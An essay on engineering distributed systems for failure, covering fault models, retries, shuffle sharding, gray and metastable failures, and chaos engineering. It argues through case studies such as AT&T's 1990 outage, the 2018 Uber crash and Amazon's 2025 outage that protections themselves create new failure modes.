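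The slogan that everything fails is an exaggeration, and Virginia Tech's *Anticipate failure and engineer systems to handle it gracefully* sensibly treats it as a rule to act "as if" everything fails. In All Things Distributed's *10 Lessons from 10 Years of Amazon Web Services* (2016), Vogels made the more interesting claim that designers can anticipate many failures, but many more are unknown when they design and build the system. If so, they need protections that work against failures nobody anticipated.

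### Four symptoms instead of a thousand causes

A server may stop because of a burned-out power supply, a technician pulling the wrong cable, or a previously unseen bug. In each case, the other machines detect only a missing reply, so a designer can prepare for that and leave the causes for later. The central technique in design for failure is to prepare for a short list of symptoms rather than an open-ended list of causes.

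The set of ways in which a design assumes its parts can misbehave is its fault model. A simple one has four entries.

| Symptom | Some possible causes | How other parts detect it | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Dead power supply, crashed program | Regular "I am alive" messages cease | Switch to a spare and restart |
| Slow | Too much work, ailing disk | The reply misses a deadline | Give up, try another copy, refuse some work |
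| Unreachable | Cut cable, misconfigured router | No connection | Use another route or site |
| Wrong | Corrupted memory, software bug | A checksum fails or copies disagree | Discard the result and use another copy |

This approach takes far less work than failure mode and effects analysis, which needs a line for every way each component can break. It also covers causes that no analyst has thought of, provided they produce one of the four symptoms. But the response is crude, and a restart may clear a bug without anyone learning that it exists.

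The symptoms are also harder to tell apart than the table suggests. When a payment service does not reply, the shop's computer cannot determine whether the service has crashed, is slow, or took the money and lost its connection before confirming. Sending the request again might charge the customer twice. Programmers therefore make the operation idempotent, so that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. For example, the shop can attach a unique number to each payment, and the service can ignore any request whose number it has already processed.

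Wrong answers cause the most trouble, because a machine that gives them may otherwise seem to work normally. Fail-fast programs reduce the problem by checking their own data and stopping at the first inconsistency instead of continuing with bad data. A more ambitious method, Byzantine fault tolerance, has several machines vote. It can handle any kind of faulty behaviour as long as fewer than a third of the machines are faulty. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, knew of no production system that used it, apparently because of its cost and complexity.

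### What happens when someone presses "buy"

An online shop with a few dozen servers needs most of the standard mechanisms for handling failure. A load balancer, which distributes incoming requests, sends each server a test message, or health check, every few seconds. If a server misses several health checks, the balancer sends its requests to other servers, and the system starts a replacement. This switch from a failed part to its substitute is called failover.

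Health checks vary in depth. *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, distinguishes between checks that a server is running, checks on its own software and disks, and checks on the other services it depends on. Deeper checks catch more problems, but AWS's *Failure management* recommends including only dependencies that the service cannot do without. If the shop's health check included its product recommendations, a failure in the recommendations would make every server look broken, although customers could still buy things.

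Once the balancer picks a healthy server, that server must call the payment service to charge the customer. The server sets a timeout, a limit on how long it will wait for a reply, because each waiting request ties up memory and connections, and too many can exhaust it. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes how to choose the limit. If the team can accept giving up wrongly on one request in a thousand, it measures how long replies normally take and sets the limit at the time within which 99.9% of them arrive. The limit is easy to get wrong. One Amazon system's limit of about 20 milliseconds worked except just after engineers installed new software, when the server also had to set up a secure connection within that time.

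If no reply comes, the server can try again. Many failures are brief or affect only some requests, and if 1% of requests fail independently of each other, a second attempt reduces the failures to 1 in 10,000. But when the payment service is overloaded, extra attempts add to its load, so the server waits longer before each one, perhaps one second, then two, then four, and gives up after a few attempts. It also adds a random amount of time, called jitter, to each wait, because otherwise a thousand servers whose requests failed at the same time would all try again at the same time. Amazon engineer Marc Brooker notes in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* that by May 2023 most of the company's software kits for customers supported both growing delays and jitter.

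A circuit breaker goes further by stopping all calls to the payment service for a while once the error rate passes a threshold, which gives the service time to recover. Amazon Builders' Library cautions that this popular device adds a second mode of behaviour that is hard to test and can slow recovery. It recommends rationing retries instead. Each retry uses a token from a limited supply, and when the tokens run out, the server can retry only at a fixed, slow rate.

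The payment service can also protect itself by rejecting some requests, which engineers call load shedding or admission control. Suppose it can handle 1,000 requests a second and 1,500 arrive. If it rejects 500, it can answer the other 1,000 promptly. If it accepts them all, the queue grows by 500 every second, and after a minute a new request must wait 30 seconds. By then the shop's server will have timed out, so the payment service spends its time on answers that won't be used. Hamilton recommends load shedding at every major boundary inside a system as well as at the entrance, since one component can be overloaded while the total load looks normal.

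The usual fix for a misbehaving program is to kill it and start a fresh copy. Hamilton repeats a suggestion from Armando Fox of Stanford that operators always stop a service abruptly instead of shutting it down normally. The recovery procedure then runs every time, so operators quickly find out if it has stopped working. Hamilton judges a design by whether the operations team would be willing to switch off any server at any time without first moving its work elsewhere.

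### Cells, and a better way to share servers

Failover can spread a failure when the request itself is the cause. If one customer's malformed request crashes a server, the system will send the next such request to another server and crash that too. Engineers limit this by dividing the service into cells, each with its own servers, data and share of the customers, so that trouble in one cell stays there. The cells have to be separate. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that requests that cross from one cell to another create dependencies and reduce the benefit, and that a complicated directory for finding the right cell moves the problem to the directory.

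If all customers share eight servers, one bad customer can bring down everything. Dividing the servers into four fixed pairs, each serving a quarter of the customers, limits the loss to the bad customer's quarter. Amazon developed shuffle sharding for Route 53, its service for looking up internet addresses. This method lets the pairs overlap, so the same eight servers can form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 different pairs, and the operator spreads customers evenly among them.

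Suppose a customer on servers 1 and 4 crashes both. The 28 pairs then divide as follows:

- 1 pair is servers 1 and 4, so its customers lose all service.
- 12 pairs include one of the two, so their customers still have one working server.
- 15 pairs include neither, so their customers notice nothing.

The bad customer fully cuts off about 1 in 28 of the others, compared with 1 in 4 under fixed pairs. This advantage grows with the number of servers, according to Amazon Builders' Library's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual servers and gives each customer's domain four of them, which allows about 730 billion combinations. Amazon can therefore ensure that no two domains share more than two servers, so an attack that overwhelms one domain's servers leaves every other domain with at least two.

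One drawback is that, in the small example, 43% of customers lose one of their two servers, whereas fixed pairs would leave three-quarters of all customers unaffected. Those who lose a server keep their service only if their software tries the other one and it has spare capacity. Several bad customers at once also do more damage than one. Two with no server in common would disable four servers and cut off the customers on 6 of the 28 pairs, or 21%, though with fixed pairs half of all customers would be cut off.

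Shuffle sharding helps only when a customer causes the trouble. It doesn't protect against common-cause failures, in which several supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason, such as a faulty update that engineers install on all eight servers.

### How much failure to allow

A company that accepts failure as normal has to decide how much to accept. A target of 99.9% availability over 30 days allows about 43 minutes of downtime (0.1% of 43,200 minutes). A 99% target allows 7.2 hours, and a 99.99% target about four minutes. Many engineering teams treat this allowance as an error budget. While some of it remains, they can release new features and run risky experiments. When it runs out, they stop releasing features and work on reliability until the service is back within its target.

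The budget helps with a problem Gray described in 1985. Changing a system often breaks it, and maintenance caused a third of the outages that remained after Gray excluded new products. Yet many outages came from known bugs with fixes that nobody had installed. Gray mostly advised leaving working software alone. A company that changes its software hundreds of times a day can't do that, but it can slow down when the changes cause too many failures.

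An error budget is the amount of downtime the company is willing to tolerate, but the next outage could still last two days. The budget also counts every minute of downtime equally, whether customers lose the ability to browse or to call an ambulance. Combined availability is also lower when services depend on one another. If a shop needs ten services to complete a sale, and each is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently, all ten are working together only about 99% of the time, so the 43 minutes of downtime a month become more than seven hours.

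### Why services with spares still go down

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, investigated why outages continued at companies that had spare parts everywhere. For each of 32 well-known internet services, they searched the web for outages in every month from 2009 to 2015 and read the first 30 results. They found 1,247 news stories and company reports describing 597 unplanned outages, and durations were given for 69% of these. Averaged across years, 25 of the 32 services missed 99.9% availability, which allows 8.8 hours of downtime a year, and 27 missed it in their worst years. Two services averaged below 99%.

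These are minimum figures, because some outages never reach the news. Popular services also attract more headlines, so the study is a poor way to compare companies' reliability. It is more useful for understanding how the protections failed. A spare helps only if the system detects the failure, the failover works, and the spare works, and Gunawi and colleagues found outages caused by problems at each step. One service monitored surges in requests to read and write data but not in requests to log in. In other cases, the backup power generators did not start, or a backup network switch did not take over. Software upgrades, among the most common causes of outages, had often passed their tests and then failed in the full system in ways that no monitor detected.

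Coverage is the probability that a system detects a part's failure and handles it correctly. In the fleet of 10,000 machines with about one failure a day, three or four failures a year will get past the protections if coverage is 99%, and about one every three years if it is 99.9%. Buying better spares, or a second spare for every machine, doesn't change these rates. By Gray's count, Tandem's coverage of hardware faults was above 99.9%. Much of what Gunawi and colleagues describe is a failure to achieve the same coverage for software, configuration and load.

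It is hard to say whether the cloud has become more reliable since. *Empirical Characterization of User Reports about Cloud Failures* (2021) relied on user complaints because operators appeared not to disclose every failure and to report some only after the media had noticed. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that public bodies evaluate the reliability of cars, while cloud services still have no standard evaluation.

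### Healthy to the monitor, broken for the user

Most of these mechanisms assume that a part is either working or stopped. Huang and colleagues, several of whom worked on Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that many parts are in neither state. They call it a gray failure when at least one user of a system observes that it is unhealthy but the system's own monitor records it as healthy. In their experience, gray failures caused most cloud incidents, although they give no count.

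In one case, some virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent, lost their network connections, for instance because of a software bug. Their health messages still reached the monitor through the physical machine they ran on, by an internal route that did not use the broken connection. The monitor kept recording them as healthy, so the failover, though working, never received the signal to start, and no recovery began until a user complained.

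A faulty part that still appears to be working can do a lot of damage. Suppose a data centre has four central switches and one of them loses messages at random. The neighbouring switches still register it as running, so they keep sending traffic through it. To build a web page, a server may have to contact 20 others, each through a randomly chosen switch. The chance that at least one of those messages passes through the bad switch is 1 − (3/4)²⁰, or 99.7%, so one faulty switch can delay almost every page. If the switch had failed completely, the network would have routed around it and users would probably have noticed nothing.

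Hardware that slows down without stopping causes similar trouble. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) gathered 101 reports of it from engineers and operators. In one, processors ran at half speed because they were short of power.

A system can also make the opposite error and treat good parts as broken. The Hadoop file system keeps several copies of each piece of data on different machines. In one incident, a user's computer with faulty memory read a good copy, found that the data did not match their checksum, and reported the copy as corrupt, then did the same with the other copies. The file system's fault model covered corrupt copies but not false reports of corruption, so it accepted the reports without checking them, marked every copy as permanently damaged, and lost the data for all users.

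Some failures have no faulty part to detect. *Lecture 5 Failures*, from Saarland Informatics Campus, describes cross-system failures, in which two services interpret the same thing differently. Each service can pass every health check, much as every component of the English reactor worked as designed.

Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring that more closely reflects what users experience. Operators can send test messages between servers and measure the delays, or pool data from thousands of machines to find a switch that loses only an occasional message. These methods help, but they can't fully capture users' experience, because no operator can track how every customer uses the system, and too many test messages burden a network that is already struggling. In a 2024 talk, also titled *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang still blamed such faults for the major breakdowns in cloud services.

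### The code that runs when something goes wrong

Even when a system detects an error, someone must have written a sensible response to it. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined how often that response was at fault. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, Hadoop's file system, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Two people independently traced each failure from its cause to its effect, and the team reproduced 73 of them. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

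In 92% of the catastrophic cases, the software had signalled an error that need not have been fatal, and the code for handling it then did the wrong thing. Among the other failures the share was only 25%. The mistakes were often embarrassingly simple:

- In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or merely recorded it in a log.
- In 8%, it shut down the whole cluster of machines in response to a much wider range of errors than the programmer had intended.
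- In 2%, the programmer had left a note such as "TODO" where the response should have been. One of these brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines.
- In another 23%, the code was wrong in a way specific to that system, but any test that ran it would have exposed the mistake.

Simple testing or review could therefore have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. Another 34%, the rest of the 92%, involved more complex mistakes, including the Hadoop file system's reliance on a computer with bad memory.

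In all but one of the cases, the programmers had anticipated the error and written a check for it, but had neglected the response. This also explains how large outages can occur despite so many protections, since error-handling code rarely runs and so is little tested in use.

The 92% figure describes only disasters that happened. It leaves out the many errors that the same systems handled correctly, so it is not the chance that a given handler will fail. Nearly half of the 48 cases came from one system, HBase, and the sample came from databases of software bugs, which record few mistakes by operators. But the practical advice has held up under a direct test. The team wrote a program that searched for the simplest mistakes in nine systems and found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice. By the time of publication, the developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of them.

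### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means causing a failure deliberately to see how a system responds, which also runs code that is otherwise rarely used. Netflix popularized the practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down the virtual machines running its services. It operates only during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that Netflix's engineers came to design routinely for the loss of a machine. That may have been the greater benefit, because it is hard to put off preparing for a failure that is certain to happen this week.

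Netflix then moved on to larger failures. In a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong it practises losing an entire region of Amazon's cloud. It cannot switch the region off, so it redirects its users elsewhere as if the region had gone. Basiri and colleagues, who worked at Netflix, gave the name chaos engineering to the general method of running such experiments on live systems. They illustrate it with the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching:

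1. Choose a measure of normal service. Netflix uses the number of videos that people start each second, which rises and falls predictably over the day.
2. Predict how the failure will affect it. If the bookmark service fails, videos should begin from the start, but people should still be able to watch them.
3. Select a small percentage of users, divide them into two groups, and make every bookmark request from one group fail.
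4. Compare the two groups. If the group without bookmarks starts noticeably fewer videos, the engineers have found a weakness.

If there is no difference, they have learned that this version of the system, under that day's load, could lose its bookmarks without stopping people from watching. But the result goes out of date quickly because Netflix changes its software and settings hundreds of times a day. Basiri and colleagues therefore want to automate the experiments and run them continuously.

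Whether an experiment passes also depends on what the engineers measured and how many users they included. Counting video starts would not reveal that the bookmark service had saved the wrong positions. Small groups keep the experiment safe, but they can hide the effects of load. If a cache fails and requests go straight to the slower service behind it, that service may easily handle the extra work from 1% of users but collapse under the extra work from all of them. Chaos Kong's regional exercises reveal more about the effects of load, but they are also riskier.

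The largest gap is in the failures that nobody injects. Hadoop's developers already had a tool for injecting errors, and Yuan and colleagues think it had probably missed the failures in their sample. Many needed a rare sequence of events to put the system into an unusual state before an error could do harm, and 38% occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time, so random injection would seldom hit the right moment. They suggest working backwards from each piece of error-handling code to construct a test that reaches it. They also found that 98% of the failures could be reproduced on three or fewer machines, so engineers can do much of this testing without touching a live service.

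The practice has spread well beyond Netflix. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) reviews 96 academic and industry sources published between 2016 and April 2024. It lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, LinkedIn and Slack among the users, along with firms in finance and healthcare, and presents chaos engineering as a complement to ordinary testing.

Tools have also become more precise. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2018) describes one that triggers individual error handlers in running Java programs. The researchers tested it on three large applications with realistic workloads, which used 339 handlers in total. Only 18 handlers let the program behave as it would have without the error. A handler can miss this strict standard and still do its job, for example by showing the user a clear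 error message. The 34 weakest handlers were more worrying because they could leave developers with failures that are hard to trace.

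## Second-order contingency: when protection creates new ways to fail

A protection can do harm by failing to work, as an untested error handler does, but it can also work as intended and cause a failure that could not have happened without it. When the cable broke on Lisbon's Glória funicular, the safety systems cut the power, which disabled one of the brakes.

In *Algorithmic Catastrophe*, the philosopher Yuk Hui (2015) gives a general reason to expect such failures. People have long used reason and technology to keep chance out of their affairs. Hui argues that automation, the latest of these efforts, introduces a new kind of chance.

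### Hui on chance and automation

Philosophers call something contingent if it could have been otherwise. Hui starts from the French theorist Paul Virilio, who wrote in 1997 of "the invention of the shipwreck in the invention of the ship" (quoted in Real Life's *Inventing the Shipwreck*). Aristotle had used "accident" both for a property that a thing could lack, such as the colour of a hull, and for an event that happens by chance. Virilio's example combines the two meanings, because a wreck happens by chance but its possibility comes with the ship.

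Hui goes back to Plato's *Protagoras*, where reason is the means of preventing chance, or *tuche*. Aristotle distinguished *tuche* from another form of chance, *to automaton*, which shares its root with "automation". Hui argues that automation now generates *tuche* of its own. This happens in what Hui calls a second nature, where natural and technical processes have grown together, as at Fukushima. It differs from the older philosophical idea that the laws of nature might have been otherwise. Hui finds an early warning in 1960 work by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics.

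Hui makes two claims. The first is that a system already presumes some failures. Umbau's *Resilient Models. Training on Volatility* quotes Hui's description of failure in algorithmic systems as "immanent to its operation and maintenance". For example, operators running 10,000 servers assume that one will die at about a certain time and have a spare ready. Chance decides only which server dies and exactly when. The second claim is that automation creates possible failures that did not exist before. Hui's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices down and back up within minutes.

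Hui also lists Amazon's principle that everything fails among the demonstrations of algorithmic catastrophe, but the principle shows only that engineers expect breakdowns, not that their preparations create new ones. To support the second claim, we need cases in which a protection itself caused the damage.

Hui's later work is more hopeful about automation. *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) claims that technics, meaning technology in the broadest sense, "attempts to eliminate contingency" (quoted in Díaz Alva's *Technics and Contingency*, 2023). A machine built as a fixed chain of causes, such as a clock, is vulnerable to unexpected events. A recursive system feeds its results back into itself and adjusts, so it can make use of them. In an interview with Geert Lovink in *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*, Hui says that a living organism can "absorb contingency and render it valuable",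 and that today's machine learning can too.

That is true of only some feedback. A thermostat corrects for a cold draught, but a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker amplifies a cough into a howl. Whether a feedback loop damps or magnifies a disturbance depends on how strongly and how quickly it reacts. Hui gives a good reason to look for failures that automation creates, but doesn't explain how to tell which automation will create them.

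Contingency in computing can mean unstable operation, unpredictability, or the production of something new. Díaz Alva sets glitches aside and studies programs that run correctly, asking the metaphysical question of whether computation can bring novelty into the world. Engineers also have reason to study systems that are working as designed, because no one calls a technician when a safeguard appears to be in order.

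### A working definition

"Second-order contingency" is a working name for a possible failure created by protections meant to absorb other failures. Hui claims that automation produces new chances of failure, and the term covers only those that protections produce. A failure is second-order if it could not happen in the same way without the protection.

Many lifts, for example, have a clamp that grips the guide rails when the car descends too fast. If the speed sensor misreads, the clamp may seize a car that is moving normally and trap its passengers between floors, which could not happen in a lift without a clamp. This case also shows that a second-order contingency can be both foreseeable and worth accepting, since being stuck is much better than falling.

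Second-order failures are easy to confuse with common-cause failures, which also defeat redundancy. Losing the single power supply behind two pumps is a common-cause failure, but adding the second pump did not create that vulnerability, because a plant with one pump would have needed the power supply too. If an automatic switch whose only purpose is to choose between the pumps jams and stops both, the failure is common-cause and second-order.

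The cost of a spare pump and the space it takes up are side effects rather than second-order contingencies, because they are certain and occur every day, whereas a contingency may never happen. Second-order contingencies also differ from what statisticians call second-order probabilities, which express doubt about a probability, such as a 70% chance that a pump's true failure rate is below 1%. That doubt concerns what people know, so it would exist even in a plant with no protections.

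In sociology, double contingency is a situation in which each of two parties decides what to do depending on what the other does, and both know it. Esposito (2017), in *Artificial Communication?*, traces the concept from Talcott Parsons to Niklas Luhmann. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side are in this position. Two automatic controllers can get stuck reacting to each other in a similar way, but they lack this mutual awareness. Esposito asks whether people can communicate with algorithms, a question that does not involve protection or breakdown.

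### Why protections add failures they do not cover

Every protection adds some failures of its own, called second-order contingencies. A protection is itself a part, so it can break. It acts on signals, such as a missed health check, that can be misleading. When it acts, it also changes the load on other parts. Failover moves a failed server's work to its neighbours, and a retry sends another request to a service that is already overloaded. A protection is a poor defence against the failures it brings, because it is what has gone wrong. Charles Perrow made a related point about safety devices.

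An engineer can add another protection to watch over the first, but that one is a part too, so the same argument applies to it. The extra layer can still help. If each of two layers independently misses 1% of the failures that reach it, together they miss one in 10,000. Protection cannot bring the risk to zero, and to tell whether a particular protection raises or lowers it, an engineer has to estimate both the risk it removes and the risk it adds.

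Coverage, or how reliably failover works, has a large effect on those numbers. Suppose a part is down 1% of the time, parts fail independently, and failover works 99% of the time. When failover doesn't work, the service stays down until someone repairs the first part, however many spares are waiting. A pair of parts can then leave users without service in two ways:

- the first part is down and failover doesn't work: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
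- the first part is down and failover works, but the spare is down too: 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.000099

A part with one spare is down about 0.0002 of the time, about 0.0001 because failover fails and about 0.0001 because the spare is also down. Adding a second spare reduces the latter figure to about 0.000001, because both spares would have to be down, but it doesn't reduce failover failures. The three-part system is therefore still down about 0.0001 of the time, a hundred times more than it would be with perfect failover.

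If each of *n* parts is down a fraction *p* of the time and coverage is *c*, the service is down a fraction *p*[(1 − *c*) + *c* *p*ⁿ⁻¹] of the time. Adding parts shrinks only the last term, so the total cannot fall below *p*(1 − *c*). For parts that are down 1% of the time, the yearly downtime is as follows.

| Number of parts | Perfect failover | Failover works 99.9% of the time | Failover works 99% of the time |
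|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 58 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 6 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 4 | 0.3 seconds | 5 minutes | 53 minutes |

With 99% coverage, the fourth part is practically useless. A team that already has three would do far better to improve the failover.

These figures still overstate the benefit of redundancy, because they count failovers that do not work when needed but leave out those that cause trouble when nothing was wrong. Even so, an imperfect pair saves almost 86 hours of downtime a year compared with a single part, so its failover equipment would have to cause that much new downtime to cancel the benefit. This is a strong argument for protection, but it weakens with each addition. The third part saves only about another 50 minutes a year, and if the extra complexity adds more downtime than that, two parts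 are better than three. Whether a protection is worth having is therefore an empirical question, and the answer for the first spare may differ from the answer for the next.

### AT&T's switches, 1990

On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States broke down for about nine hours, and roughly half of attempted calls did not go through. The network routed calls through 114 large computers called switches. AT&T's engineers had anticipated occasional faults, so a faulty switch would take itself out of service, signal its neighbours to route calls around it, reset itself within seconds, and return to work.

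A switch in New York did this that afternoon. When it came back and began to send calls again, its neighbours updated their records to show that it was working. But a software change AT&T had made a month earlier had introduced a mistake into the code that handled such messages. If a second message arrived within about a hundredth of a second, while a neighbour was still dealing with the first, it overwrote some of that neighbour's data. The neighbour's error checks detected the damage and took that neighbour out of service to reset. When it came back, it sent the same kind of messages, which knocked out other switches, including some that had only just recovered. The network settled down after engineers reduced the number of messages passing between switches.

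AT&T had anticipated a single faulty switch, and the automatic reset handled it. But the reset also created a way for a recovered switch to bring down working ones. This was also a common-cause failure, since all the switches ran the same software and shared the same mistake. That left every switch vulnerable, and the recovery procedure spread one minor fault to all of them.

If faulty switches had stayed off until a technician arrived, AT&T would probably have lost only one switch that day. But on every other occasion when a reset of a few seconds was enough, it would have lost a switch for much longer. The outage is good evidence that automatic recovery can spread a failure, but it gives little reason to think AT&T would have been better off without it.

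### Overload that outlasts its cause

The telephone network stayed in trouble long after the first switch had recovered. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) gave this pattern a name in computing, calling it a metastable failure when a system remains in a bad state after the trigger has gone. Drawing on a decade of running very large systems, they describe outages lasting from minutes to hours that can happen without broken hardware, wrong settings or software bugs. They trace many of these outages to features that improve "the efficiency or reliability of the system".

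Retries are the best-known cause. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures in hundreds of public incident reports. In a talk on the work, they illustrate the mechanism with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests begin to time out and users' software resends them, until the load reaches 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and being retried.

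Designers who anticipate lost and late replies may add retries to handle them, but those retries can create an overload that sustains itself. This risk is hard to spot in advance because the same retries are harmless on most days.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated retry storm. The server can handle 35 requests per step, and clients send 30 new ones. Clients also resend any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. A small surge caused only a brief disruption, but a larger one caused a collapse that continued after demand had returned to normal.

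By rough arithmetic, the tipping point with these settings is a queue of 140 requests, which takes the server four steps to work through. If a surge leaves a shorter queue, replies still arrive in time and the queue shrinks by five requests a step. If the queue is longer, clients send every request at least twice. The server soon receives 60 or more requests a step, the queue grows by at least 25 a step, and clients start to send third and fourth copies. The server remains fully busy but spends much of its time answering requests it has already answered.

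Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that earlier work described the symptom, overload, rather than the cause. They define a metastable fault as a cycle in which parts that would each settle if left alone keep disturbing one another. The client retries to complete its requests while the server works through its queue, and each makes the other's task harder. Of the engineering literature covered here, this comes closest to the definition of second-order contingency, because the parts' own attempts to recover keep the failure going. It also covers failures without overload, such as one at a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

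A better diagnosis of retry storms leads to better remedies than turning customers away, which is how operators usually end them. In the simulation, lengthening the wait after each retry also prevented the collapse, but it caused delays. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to give original requests a separate queue that the server handles first. All 30 new requests then get a prompt answer and generate no retries, and the server can use its five spare places per step to work through the old retries.

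They also redesigned the gaming platform's server manager and proved that the new version would settle down after disturbances of a specified kind. The proof covers every fault that such disturbances could trigger, including ones nobody has found. Someone still has to choose which disturbances to consider, and the researchers expect new ones to reveal new weaknesses, as new kinds of attack do in computer security.

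Huang and colleagues describe 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, and retries sustained more than half of them. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade were metastable. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. The public reports often left out important details, so the researchers had to use their judgement and marked some cases as only plausible. They also could not count the far more numerous times a retry fixed a problem, so we cannot tell from the study whether retries do more harm than good. Retries very probably do more good, given how many errors are brief.

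Some metastable failures have nothing to do with protection. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If its operators add a cache, a fast store of recent answers that handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle. The operators added the cache to save money, so under the working definition this failure is a side effect of efficiency rather than a second-order contingency. This means that not all metastable failures can count as evidence against protections.

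Operators may also accept the danger knowingly. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Aleksey Charapko, who helped write both papers that established the subject, points out that avoiding the danger altogether takes a lot of spare capacity that mostly sits idle. In the cache example, the operators would need a database ten times as large. Charapko would rather study the system's load carefully, make the system resistant to triggers, and protect its most vulnerable components.

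Bronson and colleagues call metastable failures black swan events because nothing in the past points to their possibility. The Amazon engineer Marc Brooker (2021) admired their paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since specialists in control systems, health care and operations research know such problems well. If Brooker is right, the failures were foreseeable, even though the people running the systems did not foresee them. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) are similarly hopeful in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, which combines queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to predict the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable, before an outage occurs.

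### One second of suppressed braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Carl Macrae's *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022) reconstructs the crash from the official investigation.

1. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change it lost access to the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path.
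2. With 1.5 seconds left, it had her as an "other" object in the car's lane. It treated her as stationary and made only a slight change of plan.
3. With 1.2 seconds left, it reclassified her as a bicycle and determined that this was an emergency.
4. A function called action suppression then delayed any emergency response for one second.
5. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The human operator braked 0.7 seconds after it.

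Uber's engineers had anticipated that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so they added a one-second delay to give the software time to check whether a hazard was real. This created a new problem, because the car also responded a second late to real hazards. At 39 miles an hour, the speed at which it hit Herzberg, a car travels about 57 feet in a second.

The risk was easy to foresee, since a one-second delay leaves one second less to respond. The engineers accepted more of one kind of error to reduce another, as the designer of any alarm must. That made sense only if something else could handle a real emergency during the delay, and the other protections were weak too. Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's software was not designed to brake hard once a crash was imminent, because its designers assumed that the operator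 would step in. The operator received no warning during the delay and had been looking away from the road for about a third of the drive. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

It is hard to say how much the lost second mattered. Police investigators calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear, which takes about half a second at an ordinary pace. Hard braking a second earlier might have given her that time, but the car was already very close. The software had also spent more than four seconds failing to classify her correctly or predict her path, which was an ordinary defect rather than a second-order one. Macrae's explanation covers Uber's organisation and culture as well as its technology, including the company's lack of a safety management system. Second-order contingency explains the lost second well, but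 only part of the accident.

### Amazon's October 2025 outage

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres disrupted websites and apps around the world for more than 14 hours. It began with DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other services depend on. Other computers find DynamoDB by looking up its address in a directory, which Amazon keeps current with automated programs. One program writes plans listing the addresses in use, and another, the updater, copies the latest plan into the directory.

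Amazon had anticipated that an updater might fail, so it ran three independent copies in separate locations. Before applying a plan, each copy checked that the plan was newer than the one in use. That night one copy was unusually slow. By the time it was ready to write DynamoDB's entry, its check was out of date and a second copy had already installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second copy, which was clearing away old plans, then deleted the one that the directory had just started to use. This left DynamoDB with no address. The automation could not repair the problem, so engineers had to restore the entry by hand.

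With a single updater, there would have been no such race. The updater could still have crashed, but the directory would then have kept its last good entry for a while, which is a milder failure than an empty entry. Amazon apparently planned for a copy that stopped, but not for one that fell far behind and then resumed.

The database was back within three hours, but the outage was less than half over. While the database was down, the system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost contact with many of the physical machines. It now tried to reconnect to all of them at once, which took so long that attempts timed out before they finished and added more attempts to the queue. This was a metastable failure because it continued after its original cause was gone. Engineers ended it by limiting the incoming work and restarting parts of the system.

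Health checks then caused further trouble. As new servers started up, the load balancers checked them before their network settings had arrived. Healthy servers failed the check, so automatic failover withdrew them, then restored them when they passed the next one. The repeated withdrawals removed capacity that customers needed. Engineers reduced the problem by turning off automatic failover.

Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of second-order contingency, because redundancy, repeated attempts and failover each contributed to the same outage. It does not show that Amazon would have done better with a single updater and no health checks, because nobody has counted the failures that the redundant updaters and health checks prevented in earlier years.

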